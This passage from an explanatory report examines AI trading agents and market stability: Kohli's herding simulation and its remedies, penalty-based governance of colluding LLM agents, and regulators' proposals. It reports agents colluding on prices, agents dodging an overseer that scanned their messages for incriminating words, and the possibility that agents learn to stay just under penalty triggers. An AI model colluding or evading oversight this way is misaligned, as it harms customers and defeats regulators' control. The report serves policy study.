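The simulated agents invest their clients' money in 20 large US stocks, whose returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent's view of a stock combines a part common to all AI models, a part specific to the company that supplied the agent's model, and a part specific to the client. Given how concentrated chatbot use was in September 2026, millions of clients would, by Kohli's formula, have views as varied as those of about 2.0 independent investors. Splitting the clients among a very large number of equally popular suppliers would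 raise that figure only to 3.5, because the common part would remain.

Each agent then applies its risk rules. Half of the agents target a fixed level of volatility, like the funds described earlier, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Agents trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large price moves. Kohli measured the damage as the fall in the index caused by the agents' own trading in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, that fall was at least 1.4%.

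The table shows how several changes affected this fall and the clients' returns, adjusted for risk.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst falls | Effect on clients' yearly return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model suppliers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
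| Different risk settings for each client | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| Last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

When Kohli repeated the combined test under 14 other sets of assumptions, the worst falls still shrank by 59% to 70%, but the effect on clients' returns was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in any of them.

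More suppliers didn't help because views about individual stocks mostly move money between stocks. An agent with a negative view of Apple sells Apple and buys something else, which leaves the market as a whole about where it was, whereas a volatility rule makes agents sell everything. The random changes backfired because they made agents trade about ten times as much, and clients paid for every trade.

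The best remedy depended on the selling rule. When every agent targeted a fixed level of volatility, giving them different settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while spreading out their trades reduced them by only 19%. Most of the volatility that triggers this rule comes from the market itself, so trading more slowly doesn't remove the signal to sell. When every agent cut its holdings after a loss, spreading out the trades reduced the worst falls by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. This rule produces sudden large sales, which do less damage when agents spread them out.

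Variety among models protects against the failure of one supplier. Kohli fed false bad news to a single supplier's agents for five days. At its lowest point, the index fell by 1.05% when that supplier served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false news reached every supplier's agents, the index fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided. This fits Wang and Saxena's finding that mixing three models didn't prevent a crash after a false headline.

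Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market. Their selling added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of about 40%. With the three remedies combined, the extra fall was 2.5 points, though the margin of error was as large as the estimate. In 2008 and 2022, when prices fell more slowly, the agents sold early and started buying again before the bottom, so they didn't deepen the final low.

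Some of this follows from how Kohli built the model. Half the agents start with the same kind of volatility rule and read volatility from the same risk model, so giving them different settings was bound to help. The agents follow formulas instead of running on language models. They trade once a day, so the simulation can't represent a four-minute crash. It also has no rival traders who could see that a large sale will continue for five days and sell ahead of it, which would make slow selling more expensive than the table shows.

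Another cost falls unevenly on clients. A volatility rule protects the person who chose it, but if a platform gives different settings to two clients with the same risk tolerance, it will sell one client's shares before the other's. In the simulation, this cost almost nothing on average, but a client who sold at the bottom might ask why another client's agent had waited.

### Written bans and enforced penalties

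The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, also changed the rules around the agents, not the agents themselves. It covered six pairings of LLM agents, three that matched a model with itself and three that matched different models. Every pairing played with no rules, with a written ban, and with penalties enforced through what the researchers call a governance graph.

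The graph is a public file that nobody can alter during a run. It lists the standings a firm can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, the penalty for each move and the steps a firm can take to restore its standing. One program turns public market results into cases. A second applies only the penalties in the file and records each decision in a permanent log. Neither program changes how much the agents choose to produce.

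Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also scored collusion in tiers, with higher tiers for worse collusion. The average tier fell from 3.1 with no rules to 1.8 with the graph. This is a large drop, since results within a regime typically differed by about one tier.

The written ban may have done so much less because it carried no penalty. In the earlier example, sellers earned $10 a day by colluding and $4 by competing, and a ban without a penalty leaves that $6 difference in place. A fine removes it if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than $6, so a regulator that catches one day of collusion in ten has to charge more than $60. A smaller fine can still help by raising the patience threshold. If the expected fine is $3 a day and a seller that undercuts its rival avoids it, the threshold rises from 0.57 to (18 − 7)/(18 − 4), or 0.79.

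Written bans on collusion sometimes work. Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices almost to cost when instructed not to collude. But the effect depends on how much the ban influences a particular model relative to its profit goal, and it could change when the vendor updates the model.

Enforcement may also fail. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, an overseer who punished sellers for their messages made almost no difference once the chief executive had threatened the sellers. That overseer looked for incriminating words, which the agents could avoid. The governance graph used production and prices, which are harder to disguise. But agents that can read the list of penalties could learn to stay just below the level that triggers one, and more capable agents would probably be better at this.

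### What supervisors propose

Financial authorities have moved from general warnings to specific ideas, but most are untested. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, proposed exploring market-wide guardrails in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). These would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public policy aims into agents' goals, and she doubted that people could realistically approve everything an agent does.

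Seers's Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible change of course, since the Bank had said for years that existing rules were enough. Parliament's Treasury Committee had already criticized the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that criticism in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

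Unlike an ordinary circuit breaker, a market-wide switch for AI agents could let people and conventional programs continue trading, which might keep some buyers in the market. But the exchange would have to know which orders came from agents, and many firms can't yet supply that information reliably. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The switch would also stop agents that were buying, and traders might rush to sell before it took effect, as they may before any halt.

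The Bank of England is studying herding through Project Logos, a collaboration with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. LLM agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers study which design features make an agent trade with the crowd. The Bank's tests concentrate on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A central bank could use such results to decide which features to regulate, though Hansen and Lee's experiments suggest that a few sentences of instructions can make agents that never herded do so often.

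Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has concentrated on firms' responsibility for their software. His speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) examined how trading firms' AI models could endanger financial stability. Global Trading, in an article also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, reported that he called for rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Holding managers responsible gives them a reason to test their agents and install limits. It is less useful against a cascade in which every agent passed its tests and did what its firm intended, because no single manager caused it.

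In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first describes how firms were using AI in 2025 and the second describes what agents could do.

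The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Business Quarter summarizes, 80% of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people control. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of the firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The survey doesn't show how much money the agents control, and that 2% could matter a great deal if they were large traders.

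Events outside finance have made the committee less comfortable. In its November report, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the way groups of agents interact.

International bodies have mainly issued guidance for individual firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Practices like these might have saved Knight, which tested and monitored its software badly. They would do less to stop 400 well-tested agents from all selling on the same headline. The FSB's 2024 report on AI did list such correlated trading among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability.

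In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) focused more on trading venues. It advised authorities and exchanges to consider new or revised circuit breakers and to review margin rules for AI-driven markets. It also asked for more disclosure from nonbank investment firms, whose use of AI is hard for supervisors to see.

Counting how many firms use each AI model may tell supervisors little about the risk of market-wide falls. In Kohli's 240 simulated economies, the concentration of model suppliers predicted almost nothing about later falls, while an index built from the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation. The index has been shown to work only in variations of the economic model that inspired it, and supervisors would have to recalibrate it once they had real data. Kohli proposes that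 platforms encrypt and add up their clients' trades, then add a little random noise, so that a supervisor sees the total without seeing any client's trades.

Real-time control would be harder with fewer clients. With 10 million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

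### When one safeguard undermines another

Firms in a supply chain order more steadily when they can see what customers are buying. But the same data could help competing retailers detect each other's discounts, which would make collusion easier to sustain.

One solution is to send data only up the chain, so that each retailer reports to its supplier and never to a rival. This works until several competing retailers use the same supplier or ordering software. The supplier or software vendor then holds all their data, much as RealPage did for landlords. Publishing only totals doesn't help if there are few retailers. If two retailers sold 100 cases between them and one sold 60, it knows the other sold 40.

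The RealPage settlement allows only old data for training models. Restricting vendors to old data wouldn't work well in a supply chain, because an ordering agent needs this week's sales. A vendor could instead keep each customer's data separate and send a supplier only the figures for that supplier's own products. The agents would then lose any warning they could get from data on their rivals' customers, such as an early sign of a shortage.

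The size of the price step creates a similar conflict in securities markets. Smaller steps limit how far market makers' prices can stay above cost, but they also make it cheap to jump ahead of a standing offer, so traders have less reason to post large ones. When US regulators widened the step from 1 cent to 5 cents for some smaller companies' stocks between 2016 and 2018, both the gap between buying and selling prices and the number of shares offered at the best price grew. An exchange that cuts the step to discourage collusion may leave fewer offers near the current price to absorb a sudden sale.

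Public prices help buyers find the cheapest seller, but they also let sellers see who has undercut them. Anonymous orders on NASDAQ let traders see prices without seeing who had posted them. Petrol stations can't post prices anonymously, since drivers have to know where to go. Hiding past prices from everyone would also stop some collusion, as it did among Dou and colleagues' speculators, but investors would then have less information about what an asset is worth.

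Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won creates a similar conflict. It made the simple programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions compete, but it could help more capable programs collude. An auctioneer that wants competitive bids would need to know which kind of program bidders are using, and bidders can replace their software without telling anyone.
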